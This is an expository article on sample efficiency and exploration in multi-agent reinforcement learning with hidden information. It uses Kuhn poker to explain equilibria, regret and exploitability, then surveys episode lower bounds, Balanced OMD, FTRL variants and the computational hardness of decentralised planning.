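# Multi-agent reinforcement learning under incomplete information: sample efficiency and exploration

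## What does it mean to learn when each agent sees only part of the game?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error while other agents act, and often learn, in the same environment. An agent is a program that observes something, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Learning is harder when each agent sees only part of the situation, as when a poker player cannot see the other hand or a robot in a team sees only what its own camera shows. Much of the research concerns sample efficiency (how much play an agent needs before it plays well) and exploration (how it chooses what to try). An agent can rarely try everything. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) puts the number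 of information states in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at more than 6 × 10^161.

### A three-card game

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one unit into the pot and draw one card from a pack containing a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays face down. Player 1 either bets one more unit or passes, and player 2 then has the same choice. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 either calls (matches the bet) or folds. A player who folds, or passes after the other has bet, loses one unit. Otherwise the higher card wins, taking one unit from the other player if both passed and two if both bet. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, the game has thirty possible plays.

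One complete hand is an episode. An information set, or infoset, is the set of all situations that a player cannot tell apart, given what it has seen and done. For example, a player who holds the Queen at the start of a hand cannot tell whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, so those two situations form a single infoset. Each player has six infosets, one for each card at each of two points in the betting. A policy gives the probability of each action at each infoset. The table shows the best policies for both players, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that exploit weak opponents, uses as its reference. Each entry is the probability of betting or calling, and α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

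| Infosets | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first move | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1, after passing and facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Player 2, after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Both players also have perfect recall, meaning that neither forgets anything it has seen or done. For example, if player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, it must have been dealt the Queen and then passed.

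The 1/3 in the third row is the rate at which player 2 bluffs, betting a Jack that cannot win a showdown in the hope that player 1 folds. If player 2 never bluffed, a bet after a pass would always mean the King, and player 1 could safely fold every Queen. If player 2 bluffed with every Jack, a Queen facing a bet would be ahead half the time, and player 1 should always call. Player 2 should therefore bluff at the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for a player 1 holding the Queen. Folding loses 1. If player 2 bets every King and a fraction q of its Jacks, a call wins 2 with probability q/(1+q) and loses 2 with probability 1/(1+q). The average is −2(1−q)/(1+q), which equals −1 exactly when q is 1/3. Player 2 must also choose at random which Jacks to bet, because an opponent who could predict the bluffs would call them and fold to the other bets.

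### Equilibrium, exploitability and regret

The policies in the table form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Kuhn showed that player 2 has one equilibrium policy, while player 1 has a family of them, one for each value of α. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and in every equilibrium player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. Kuhn attributed this loss to player 1 having to act first.

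Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by how much best-responding opponents can gain against them. If player 2 follows the table but never bluffs, player 1's best response is to fold every Queen to a bet and bet every King. This wins 1/18 per hand, whereas an equilibrium policy would lose 1/18. Bluffing with every Jack is a worse mistake, because player 1 can then win 1/6 per hand by calling with every Queen and passing every King to lure a bet.

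Papers report exploitability on different scales. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), a paper on choosing among several equilibria, uses NashConv, the sum of what a best response earns against each player. NashConv was at most about 10^-16, which is rounding error, at forty points along player 1's family of equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker. If player 1 plays an equilibrium policy and player 2 never bluffs, each best response earns 1/18, so NashConv is 1/9. Papers that average over the players would report 1/18 for the same pair.

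Finding a best response by playing takes longer than the size of the game suggests. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) had a learner play as player 1 against opponents with fixed policies. They ruled out plainly bad actions in advance, which left two unknown numbers: how often the opponent bluffed with the Jack and how often it called with the Queen. The learner needed about 200 hands to come close to the best response against one typical opponent, and several hundred against most others. A second method, which chose among seven ready-made policies according to their results, had still not come close after 900 hands. Results also depended on how the learner played while learning. Equilibrium policies with a high α gave better results than those with a low α, although all of them have the same value at equilibrium. High-α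 policies bet and call more often, which reveals more of the opponent's habits.

Regret covers a whole run of learning, unlike exploitability, which describes the policies at one moment. It is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned than the learner did over all episodes, against the same sequence of opponents. Suppose player 1 plays an equilibrium policy for 1,800 hands against the opponent who never bluffs. Player 1 loses 100 units on average, while the best fixed policy would have won 100, so the regret is 200.

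In two-player zero-sum games, low regret leads to equilibrium. If both players learn with low regret, the averages of the policies they used form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, give the standard result, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{NashConv}(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}$$

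where T is the number of episodes, R₁ and R₂ are the two players' regrets, and μ̄ and ν̄ are their average policies. The proof is short. Each regret compares the best fixed policy's earnings with the player's actual earnings. Since one player's actual earnings are the other's losses, they cancel when the two regrets are added. What remains, divided by T, is the amount that a best response would earn per episode against player 2's average policy, plus the same amount against player 1's. If each regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, the distance to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

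Averaging policies separately at each infoset can give the wrong policy. Suppose player 1 uses two policies equally often. One always bets a Queen immediately, but would fold it if it had passed and then faced a bet. The other always passes a Queen and then calls. Averaging at each infoset would give a player who calls half the time after passing, but only the second policy ever reaches that decision, so the correct average always calls there. Bai and colleagues weight each policy properly by averaging the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own actions. Their result applies only to the average policy. The policies in use at the end of training may still be cycling, because each player has been learning against an opponent who was also changing.

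### Hidden moves and unknown rules

In Kuhn poker, neither player sees the other's card, but both know the rules, including the deck, the order of betting and the payoffs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) distinguishes imperfect information from incomplete information. Information is imperfect when players do not know some earlier moves, including chance moves such as the deal. It is incomplete when they do not know the game itself, such as the other players' payoffs or available actions.

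Harsanyi made games of incomplete information easier to analyse by turning them into games of complete but imperfect information. In his example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1 must form a belief about firm 2's costs, then about what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, then about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this endless chain of beliefs with a lottery at the start of the game, which draws each firm's costs and whatever each firm finds out about its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own part of the draw. They now know the rules and are unsure only of the outcome of a chance move, just as a poker player is unsure of a face-down card.

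The conversion requires all the players' beliefs to follow from one common set of odds. When they do, a method for games with hidden cards also works for games with unknown costs or goals. A learning program usually has a further problem, because it may begin without the rules, the odds or the payoffs and have to work them out from play. Harsanyi's lottery does not help with that, since its players already know the odds.

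### The formal model

The most general model in common use is the partially observable Markov game (POMG), also known as a partially observable stochastic game. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) defines it for any number of players. An episode lasts H steps and begins in a random state, which is a full description of the situation. At each step, every player receives its own observation, whose probabilities depend on the state. All players then choose actions simultaneously, and the current state and everyone's actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each player collects its own rewards during the episode. Players never see the state or each other's observations and actions.

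A player in a POMG therefore has to act on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Each history serves as an infoset. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

Two special cases account for most of the research. The first is the tree-shaped game with perfect recall, in which only one sequence of earlier states and actions leads to each state. Kuhn poker and larger card games are examples. Theorists measure such a game by its number of infosets and actions. Each player in Kuhn poker has six infosets and two actions. Liu and colleagues note that the number of infosets typically grows exponentially with the length of the game. Trees also don't suit many physical tasks, because a robot may reach the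 same doorway by either of two corridors, and its sensors may give different readings in the same place.

In the other special case, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), all agents are on one team and receive the same reward. Teammates have no one to deceive, and Amato notes that there is always a best joint policy in which nobody acts at random, unlike in Kuhn poker. But each member must choose without knowing what the others have just seen. An equilibrium is also a weaker guarantee for a team, because it only rules out improvement by one member alone, and two members who changed together might still do much better.

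### How the agents learn

Most methods estimate the value of a situation: the total reward that an agent can expect from there to the end of the episode, given everyone's policies. Some learn the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and the method changes them in the direction that raises the expected reward J. In its basic form that direction is

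$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where π(a|h) is the probability of action a after history h, and G is the reward that followed. In practice the learner plays some episodes, makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it, and averages. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the commonest version, also limits how far one update can move the policy. These estimates are noisy. A call with the Queen may win two units in one hand and lose two in the next, though the decision was the same.

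A critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward, reduces some of that noise. The method subtracts this estimate from the reward received. At equilibrium, player 1 can expect −1 from a hand with the Jack and +7/6 from a hand with the King. Losing one unit with the Jack therefore matches the expected result and gives no reason to change the policy, while winning only one unit with the King is slightly worse than expected. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the advantage as the expected difference in reward between one action and the average over all actions. Most policy-gradient methods use an estimate of it.

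In self-play, the learning algorithm controls all the players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) describes it as interaction with copies or past versions of the agent. Self-play needs no human opponents, and the opposition improves as the agent does. It is also the natural setting for the regret result above, because the algorithm can make sure that both sides learn with low regret, whereas it controls only one side when it faces an outside opponent.

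Centralised training with decentralised execution relaxes the limits on what information can be used, but only during training. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of cooperative combat tasks in a video game, the learning algorithm may use the full state and every unit's history, but each trained policy may use only its own unit's history. The extra information can conveniently be given to a critic, because the critic is not needed after training. In Kuhn poker, the critic could receive both players' cards while the policy receives only its own player's card. The approach requires a simulator or laboratory in which the hidden information is available.

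### Counting the cost

How hard it is to learn depends first on what the learner finds out from play. With full feedback, it knows the game and can calculate what every action would have earned, which in Kuhn poker means going through all thirty plays. A simulator that can be reset gives less information, but it lets the learner set up a chosen situation, such as a Queen against a King with a bet on the table, then try a call, return to the same point and try a fold. Bandit feedback gives the least information, because the learner sees only what happened to it in the episodes it played. A player who folds, for example, may never learn what the other card was.

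Papers also count different things. Sample complexity usually means the number of episodes needed to reach a given quality of play, but experimental papers often count environment steps, the moves within episodes. Ten thousand hands of Kuhn poker contain at most thirty thousand actions, while ten thousand episodes of a thousand steps each contain ten million. Gradient steps, the updates to the neural network, can far outnumber episodes because many methods store past play and train on it repeatedly. Computing time includes all of this plus any planning between episodes.

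A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker games, needs no sampled episodes in its basic form, but it works through the entire game tree at every iteration, which is slow and takes a lot of memory in a large game. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues learns a broad class of POMGs from a moderate number of episodes, but like every other method with proven guarantees for problems this general, it needs computing time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Which measure matters most depends on the application. A card game is easy to replay on a computer, so a learner that needs many episodes may be acceptable. Episodes are scarce when the learner trains with robots, or with human opponents who leave after a hundred hands.

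Several things increase the number of samples that agents need. A game may have too many information sets to visit, and observations may reveal too little about the state. The other learners keep changing, so old experience goes out of date, and chance events, such as the deal of the cards, hide the effect of a good decision. Self-play can miss situations that a stronger opponent would seek out, and teammates may discover a useful plan only if several of them try something new at once.

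## How many games must be played to learn a good strategy?

The number of infosets is the easiest of these factors to study alone. For two-player zero-sum games with a tree structure and perfect recall, theorists know almost exactly how many episodes a learner needs in the worst case. Their results assume bandit feedback, meaning that each player sees only its own infosets, actions and rewards, and starts without knowing the odds or the payoffs.

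### The least that any learner needs

Let X and Y be the two players' numbers of infosets, A and B the numbers of actions they have at each infoset, and ε the highest NashConv that counts as good enough. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues proved that for every learning algorithm there is some game of this size in which it needs at least

$$T \ge c\,\frac{XA+YB}{\varepsilon^2}$$

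episodes, where c is a constant that does not depend on the game. The product XA is the number of infoset-action pairs, and so the number of probabilities in player 1's policy.

The division by ε² comes from the randomness of outcomes. After 100 coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from its true value by five percentage points, and reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time therefore looks fair for thousands of tosses. In general, detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² trials.

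Bai and colleagues derived the factor XA by embedding a bandit problem in a game tree. In a bandit problem, a player chooses among slot-machine arms that pay out at different unknown rates, and pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. If a player makes H decisions in a row, with A actions each, and receives a random reward only at the end, then each complete sequence of actions works as one arm, and the tree contains A^H arms. If one sequence pays slightly more often than the rest, the player can find it only by trying each one about 1/ε² times. With ten decisions and two actions each, the tree has 1,024 arms and 1,023 infosets, so XA, the number of infoset-action pairs, is 2,046, about twice the number of arms.

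Bai and colleagues also point to a simpler construction with a single decision. The player receives one of X cards and picks one of A actions, and the best action for one card is unrelated to the best action for another. Each card requires about A/ε² trials but turns up in only one episode out of X, so the player needs about XA/ε² episodes in total. The opponent does nothing in either construction, and the number of episodes needed comes entirely from the number of situations that the player must learn about separately.

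Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, extended the bound to algorithms that need to succeed only with high probability. They also showed that the number of episodes needed grows by a further factor of H, the length of the game, if infosets can have different numbers of actions. In their example, a player chooses once among K actions and then collects the same random reward H times. Because a single draw determines every reward in the episode, the noise is H times as large, and the player needs about H²K/ε² episodes even though the tree has only about HK actions.

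### From X⁴A³ to XA

A lower bound is informative only if some algorithm comes close to it. Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm (2021), in *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, gave the first algorithm for these trees with both regret proportional to √T and computing time per episode proportional to the size of the tree. Their learner receives less information than the setting above allows, because it sees only its total payoff, not the path the game took. Bai and colleagues used the paper's theorem to derive a requirement of (X⁴A³ + Y⁴B³)/ε² episodes.

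Farina and colleagues acknowledge that, despite this guarantee, self-play with their algorithm may not converge to an equilibrium. The guarantee limits the expected regret against each fixed policy separately. Reaching equilibrium through self-play requires low regret against whichever policy turns out to have been best, and luck in a particular run can make some policy look very good in hindsight.

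Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, closed this gap with IXOMD (implicit exploration online mirror descent), an algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability in about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² episodes. Bai and colleagues then removed the remaining factor of X with Balanced Online Mirror Descent (Balanced OMD). The table shows what these exponents mean in practice, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of the game's length. Every entry still has to be divided by ε².

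| Result | Player 1's term | Kuhn poker, both players | 1,000 infosets and 2 actions per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and colleagues | X⁴A³ | 20,736 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Kozuno and colleagues | X²A | 144 | 4,000,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | XA | 24 | 4,000 |
| Lower bound | XA | 24 | 4,000 |

A learner could instead use its episodes to build a complete model of the game and then solve the model. Bai and colleagues list a guarantee of S²AB/ε² for this approach, where S is the number of underlying states, or SAB/ε² if the learner starts with the correct probability of each game it might be facing. A state includes everything hidden from the players, so a game can have far more states than infosets.

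### Why random play neglects large branches

Bai and colleagues removed the last factor of X by accounting for the tree's shape. Choosing every action with equal probability is the simplest way to explore, but in a lopsided tree it spreads the visits very unevenly.

Suppose a player faces up to five decisions in a row, each between leaving and going on. Each of the five exits leads to its own final decision. Going on all five times leads to one of 95 other final decisions, picked uniformly at random. This makes 100 final decisions in total, each with two actions. A player who chooses at random leaves immediately in half of all episodes and goes on all five times in only one out of 32. In 30,400 episodes, it reaches the final decision behind the first exit about 15,200 times, but each of the 95 that follow going on every time only about ten times. Ten visits are far too few to compare two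 actions, even though the best policy may well be to go on every time.

A balanced exploration policy chooses each action in proportion to the number of infosets that lie beyond it. At the first decision, one final infoset lies behind the exit and 99 lie further on, so the player continues with probability 99/100. At the next four decisions, it continues with probabilities 98/99, 97/98, 96/97 and 95/96. The five probabilities multiply to 95/100, which a chance move divides equally among 95 infosets. The player therefore reaches each final infoset with probability 1/100, or about 304 times in 30,400 episodes.

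| Final decision | Visits under uniform play | Visits under balanced play |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the first exit | 15,200 | 304 |
| Behind the fifth exit | 950 | 304 |
| Each of the 95 at the end | 10 | 304 |

Bai and colleagues define one such policy for each step h of the game. Before step h, it chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of infosets at step h that can follow it. From step h onwards, it chooses uniformly.

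Their proof uses a related property, which the example also illustrates. For any policy, each action at the final decisions has a ratio, which is the probability that the policy's own choices lead to that action divided by the same probability under the balanced policy. These ratios always sum to 200, the number of final actions. A policy that leaves immediately and then picks a fixed action has a single nonzero ratio, 1/(0.01 × 0.5) = 200. One that always goes on has 95 nonzero ratios of 1/(0.95 × 0.5), which also sum to 200. With uniform play in the denominator, the first sum would be 4 and the second 6,080. The balanced policy thus protects the learner against the worst case, because no candidate policy is much harder to assess than any other.

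### Balanced OMD step by step

Balanced OMD uses the balanced policy as a reference for measurement, while the player follows a separate policy that starts out uniform and changes after every episode. In self-play, each player runs the algorithm separately.

A player begins by playing one episode with its current policy μ and recording its infosets, actions and rewards. It then estimates how much each action would lose, where loss means one minus the reward. For an action a that it took at infoset x, the estimate is

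$$\tilde\ell(x,a)=\frac{1-r}{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma\,\mu^{\star}_{1:h}(x,a)}$$

where r is the reward, μ₁:ₕ(x,a) is the product of the player's own probabilities for all its actions up to and including this one, μ* is the balanced policy for that step, and γ is a small number. Every action that the player did not take gets an estimate of zero.

In Kuhn poker, for example, losses can be scaled so that losing two units counts as 1 and winning two units counts as 0. Suppose player 1 holds the Queen, passes with probability 0.8, then calls a bet with probability 0.5 and loses two units. The product of the player's own probabilities is 0.4, so without the γ term, the estimated loss for the call would be 1/0.4 = 2.5. The player makes these choices in 40% of such hands and records an estimate of zero in the others, so the estimates average out to the true loss.

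The γ term makes the estimates slightly too low but prevents any single estimate from becoming enormous. Here the balanced policy for the second decision would always pass first, because a bet leaves player 1 with no further decision, and would then call half the time. With γ = 0.1, the estimate becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 2.2, and the average falls from 1 to 0.89. If the player's own probability were 0.001, the unadjusted estimate would be 1,000, while the adjusted one would be about 20. Kozuno and colleagues used this method, called implicit exploration, to obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability. The method also makes rarely tried actions look a little better than they are, which encourages the player to keep trying them.

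The player then updates its policy by solving

$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mu}\Big\{\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^{\,t}\rangle+\frac{1}{\eta}\,D(\mu\,\|\,\mu^t)\Big\}$$

where the first term is the estimated loss of a candidate policy μ, D measures how far that candidate is from the current policy, and η is the step size. IXOMD gives every infoset equal weight in D. Balanced OMD divides each infoset's contribution by the balanced policy's probability of choosing the actions that lead there, and this change removes the extra factor of X.

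At its last decision, the player multiplies the probability of the action it took by exp(−ημ*ℓ̃) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With η = 0.2, the lost call lowers the probability of calling from 0.5 to about 0.44. The algorithm then adjusts the probability of the earlier pass. It changes nothing at infosets the player did not visit, so the computing time depends on the length of the game, not the size of the tree.

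After the last episode, each player outputs its average policy, weighted by whole sequences of actions as in the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two averages have a NashConv of at most ε after a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{H^3(XA+YB)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{3H(XA+YB)}{\delta}$$

This matches the lower bound except for the factor H³ and the logarithm. Bai and colleagues obtained the same dependence on XA for a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that does play the balanced policies, using each for the opening moves of some episodes.

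### Putting numbers into the bound

In Kuhn poker, XA + YB is 24, so for ε = 0.01 the lower bound is 24/0.0001 = 240,000 hands, ignoring constants. The game has only thirty possible plays, so the learner would see each one 8,000 times on average. Results range over four units, so this ε corresponds to 0.04 of a unit per hand, a little over a third of the NashConv when player 2 never bluffs. The guarantee for Balanced OMD multiplies the lower bound by H³ and a logarithm. With H = 2 and a 1% chance of failure, that gives about 18 million hands, again ignoring constants.

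Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is noughts and crosses in which neither player sees where the other has moved. It has about 23.3 million infosets. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.3 × 10^11 games if we count one action at each infoset and 2.1 × 10^12 if we count nine. The correct figure lies in between, since players have fewer cells to choose from as the board fills up. At 10,000 games per second, the lower figure would take about nine months and the higher one more than six years.

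These are worst-case figures. The theorem shows that some game with this many infosets and actions is that hard, but Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe itself may be easier. No algorithm can be guaranteed to do better based on the game's size alone.

A bound linear in the number of infosets can still require too many games to be practical, because that number grows exponentially with the game's depth. With two actions per decision, 20 decisions in a row produce about a million infosets and 40 produce about a trillion, even if the player observes nothing in between. Each card or opposing move the player sees multiplies the number further.

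A player of a large game will therefore reach most infosets for the first time when its play counts, and must apply what it learned at similar ones. In discussing experiments, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) contrasts small games, where success requires a precise policy at a handful of infosets that come up repeatedly, with large games, where it requires strong play at a vast number of infosets that the learner has never visited. The lower bound does not apply when a learner can exploit similarities between infosets, because the hard games used to prove it have no such similarities.

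### Learning without a map of the tree

To calculate the balanced policies, a player must know which infosets in its own tree can follow which actions, but not the odds or the payoffs. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because one pass through the tree is enough to extract this information. The requirement is mild for a card game with published rules, but less so for a simulator whose possible observations nobody has listed, or for a tree too large to pass through. IXOMD needs only the actions available at the infosets it reaches, plus rough limits on the number of actions and the length of the game.

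Fiegel and colleagues developed two algorithms that choose each new policy using the sum of all past loss estimates, a method known as follow the regularised leader (FTRL). Balanced FTRL requires the game tree in advance and needs about H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² episodes, where A_X and B_Y are the players' total numbers of actions over all their infosets. This matches the lower bound for games with varying numbers of actions, up to logarithmic factors. Adaptive FTRL starts without the tree and needs only about H times as many episodes.

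Adaptive FTRL replaces the map with a running estimate of how often chance and the opponent allow the player to reach each infoset. After each visit to an infoset, the algorithm adds to its estimate 1 divided by the player's probability of making the choices that led there, with a small correction like the γ term above. As the estimate grows, the algorithm takes smaller steps at that infoset. It takes large steps at new infosets, so a few visits are enough to change the policy there substantially.

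In experiments, these differences almost disappeared. Fiegel and colleagues compared IXOMD, Balanced OMD and their own algorithms on Kuhn poker, the larger Leduc poker and liar's dice, in which each player has 12, 1,092 and 24,570 actions in total. With the step sizes that the theory prescribes, the algorithms did barely better than their worst-case guarantees. The researchers therefore tuned the step sizes separately for each algorithm and game, which required extra episodes not included in the bounds. After tuning, all the algorithms performed about equally well, although Adaptive FTRL was slightly worse and a modified version of it slightly better. IXOMD's guarantee is worse than Balanced OMD's by a factor of the number of infosets, a difference that should have been obvious in liar's dice. Either that guarantee is too pessimistic, or these games are not lopsided enough to expose the weakness.

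### More than two players

Low regret does not guarantee an approximate Nash equilibrium in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, note that computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist. Researchers therefore aim for correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on a shared random draw. For example, a mediator could draw a set of policies and privately recommend actions to each player.

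Definitions of correlated equilibrium differ in what a player knows when it decides whether to deviate. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by deciding before the game to ignore the mediator and follow its own policy. If every player runs Balanced OMD, a random draw from the joint policies used in training is approximately such an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues showed that this takes about H³ max(XᵢAᵢ)/ε² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, where Xᵢ and Aᵢ are the numbers of infosets and actions for player i. Apart from the logarithm, the bound depends on the largest XᵢAᵢ among the players, so adding players with smaller trees hardly raises it.

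An extensive-form correlated equilibrium is stricter than the coarse version. A player may see a recommendation before deciding whether to disobey it, and receives no more advice after disobeying. The player can infer from recommendations what the others are likely to do, which gives it more ways to gain by deviating. Song and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns such equilibria from bandit feedback within a guaranteed number of episodes, about max(XᵢAᵢ²)/ε². They also defined a family of still stricter equilibria, in which a player may see and reject up to K recommendations. Learning these takes about max(XᵢAᵢ^(K+1))/ε² episodes. For a player with 1,000 infosets and three actions and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 90 million episodes for K = 1 and 270 million for K = 2, compared with 30 million for the coarse version.

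### Easier games

Worst-case bounds are the same for all games of a given size, though some games are easier to learn than others. Most work on how sample complexity varies between such games concerns matrix games, in which both players choose once and simultaneously. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, proved the first lower bounds that depend on the game's payoffs. In one of their examples, each player has two actions, and player 1 receives one unit if the actions match and nothing otherwise. Finding policies for this game whose average payoff is within ε of the game's value takes about 1/ε samples, while finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes about 1/ε².

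At equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and the average payoff is 1/2. If they instead choose the first action with probabilities 0.5 + a and 0.5 + b, the payoff is 0.5 + 2ab, while NashConv is |a| + |b|. With a and b both equal to 0.1, the payoff is off by only 0.02, but NashConv is 0.2. The payoff error is smaller because it depends on the product of the two deviations, whereas NashConv adds their sizes. A learner can therefore estimate a game's value accurately long before its strategy is hard to exploit.

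Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, studied self-play in which each player sees only its own noisy payoff. They let both players use Tsallis-INF, an existing bandit algorithm, and proved that each player's regret is at most of the order of

$$c_1\log T+\sqrt{c_2T}$$

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. If the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, c₂ is zero and only the logarithm remains. With all constants set to one, average regret then falls to 0.01 after about 650 rounds, compared with 10,000 rounds when regret grows as √T. If the equilibrium does require randomising, c₂ is still small when it uses few of the available actions.

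The logarithmic case is of little use in poker, because bluffing requires randomisation. Tree games are also awkward to treat as matrix games, because each action in the matrix is a complete plan that specifies what the player does at every information set. A Kuhn poker player with six information sets and two actions at each already has 2⁶ = 64 plans.

*On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid this explosion when a player faces a fixed opponent and knows the payoffs. Its algorithms treat each plan as a bandit arm but share data between plans. Whenever the player follows a plan that could have led to a particular end, that game counts as evidence about how likely the end is, even if the game ended differently. The resulting bounds add up one term for each possible end of the game instead of one for each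 plan, and the terms are small when inferior plans are clearly worse than the best one. In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a blind version of noughts and crosses with millions of states, the algorithms consistently did better than the alternatives. Both assumptions matter, however, because an opponent who is learning is not fixed, and a player who must also discover the payoffs learns about an end only by reaching it.

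### Opponents who change

Against an arbitrary opponent, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √T over T rounds, even in simple matrix games. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) obtains logarithmic bounds by using a weaker benchmark, the highest payoff the player could guarantee with a single fixed action if it knew the game. When the game has a strict equilibrium without randomisation, this benchmark equals the value of the game, so a logarithmic bound is a strong result. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed action can lose every round, so the benchmark is very easy to meet.

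Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single policy, which may do poorly if conditions change halfway through play. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) instead uses a stricter standard for game trees. It compares the learner with a sequence of policies that stays constant within each of K stretches of play but may change between them. The paper's algorithm, TrackEFG, largely follows Balanced OMD and also needs the shape of the tree. After each episode, it mixes a little uniform play into the policy at the infosets it visited, so that no action's probability falls too low to recover when conditions change.

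If the learner knows K roughly and tunes the algorithm to it, its expected regret is of order √(KHNT), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is its total number of actions. Bringing the average regret down to ε then takes about KHN/ε² episodes. Ten stretches therefore require ten times as many episodes as one, about as many as learning each stretch from scratch. The theorem also assumes that the changes are fixed in advance, which rules out an opponent who adapts to what the learner does.

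## When does hidden information make learning exponentially expensive?

The bounds for tree games grow with the number of infosets, so long games require many episodes because they have many infosets. A game with only a few hidden states has a much shorter description, and agents can sometimes learn it from far fewer episodes. In the worst case, however, the number of episodes still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

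### A lock that gives no clues

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps and receives a reward only if all 20 presses match a secret code. The hidden state has just two values, "no mistake so far" and "mistake already made", and the agent gets the same blank observation in both until the last step. A failed attempt rules out only that sequence. As in the bandit problems behind the lower bound for tree games, the agent may have to try all A^H sequences, here 2^20 = 1,048,576.

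If the lock instead clicks after every correct press, the agent learns where it went wrong, and each failed attempt reveals one digit of the code. It then needs at most 21 attempts, and 11 on average. The code is the same length as before, so the difference comes entirely from what the agent observes.

The silent lock is much harder to open with several agents. If every step requires the right combination of presses from the whole team, A becomes the number of joint actions, which is the product of the agents' action counts.

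| Agents with two buttons each | Joint actions | Most attempts, silent lock | Most attempts, clicking lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 61 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 621 |

Liu and colleagues credit Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) with the general result that, even for a single agent, finding a near-optimal policy can take a number of episodes exponential in the episode length.

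### Too many episodes or too much calculation

The silent lock is statistically hard, meaning that learning the code takes too many episodes. It requires almost no computation, because anyone with the full rules can read the code from them. Other problems are computationally hard, meaning that even a planner with the full rules would need too much computing time.

Cooperative teams are the standard example. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared planning problems with a known model and fewer steps than states. With one agent that sees the state, planning takes polynomial time. With one agent that sees only part of the state, planning is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents who each see something different (a Dec-POMDP), planning is NEXP-complete.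 This rules out any polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time.

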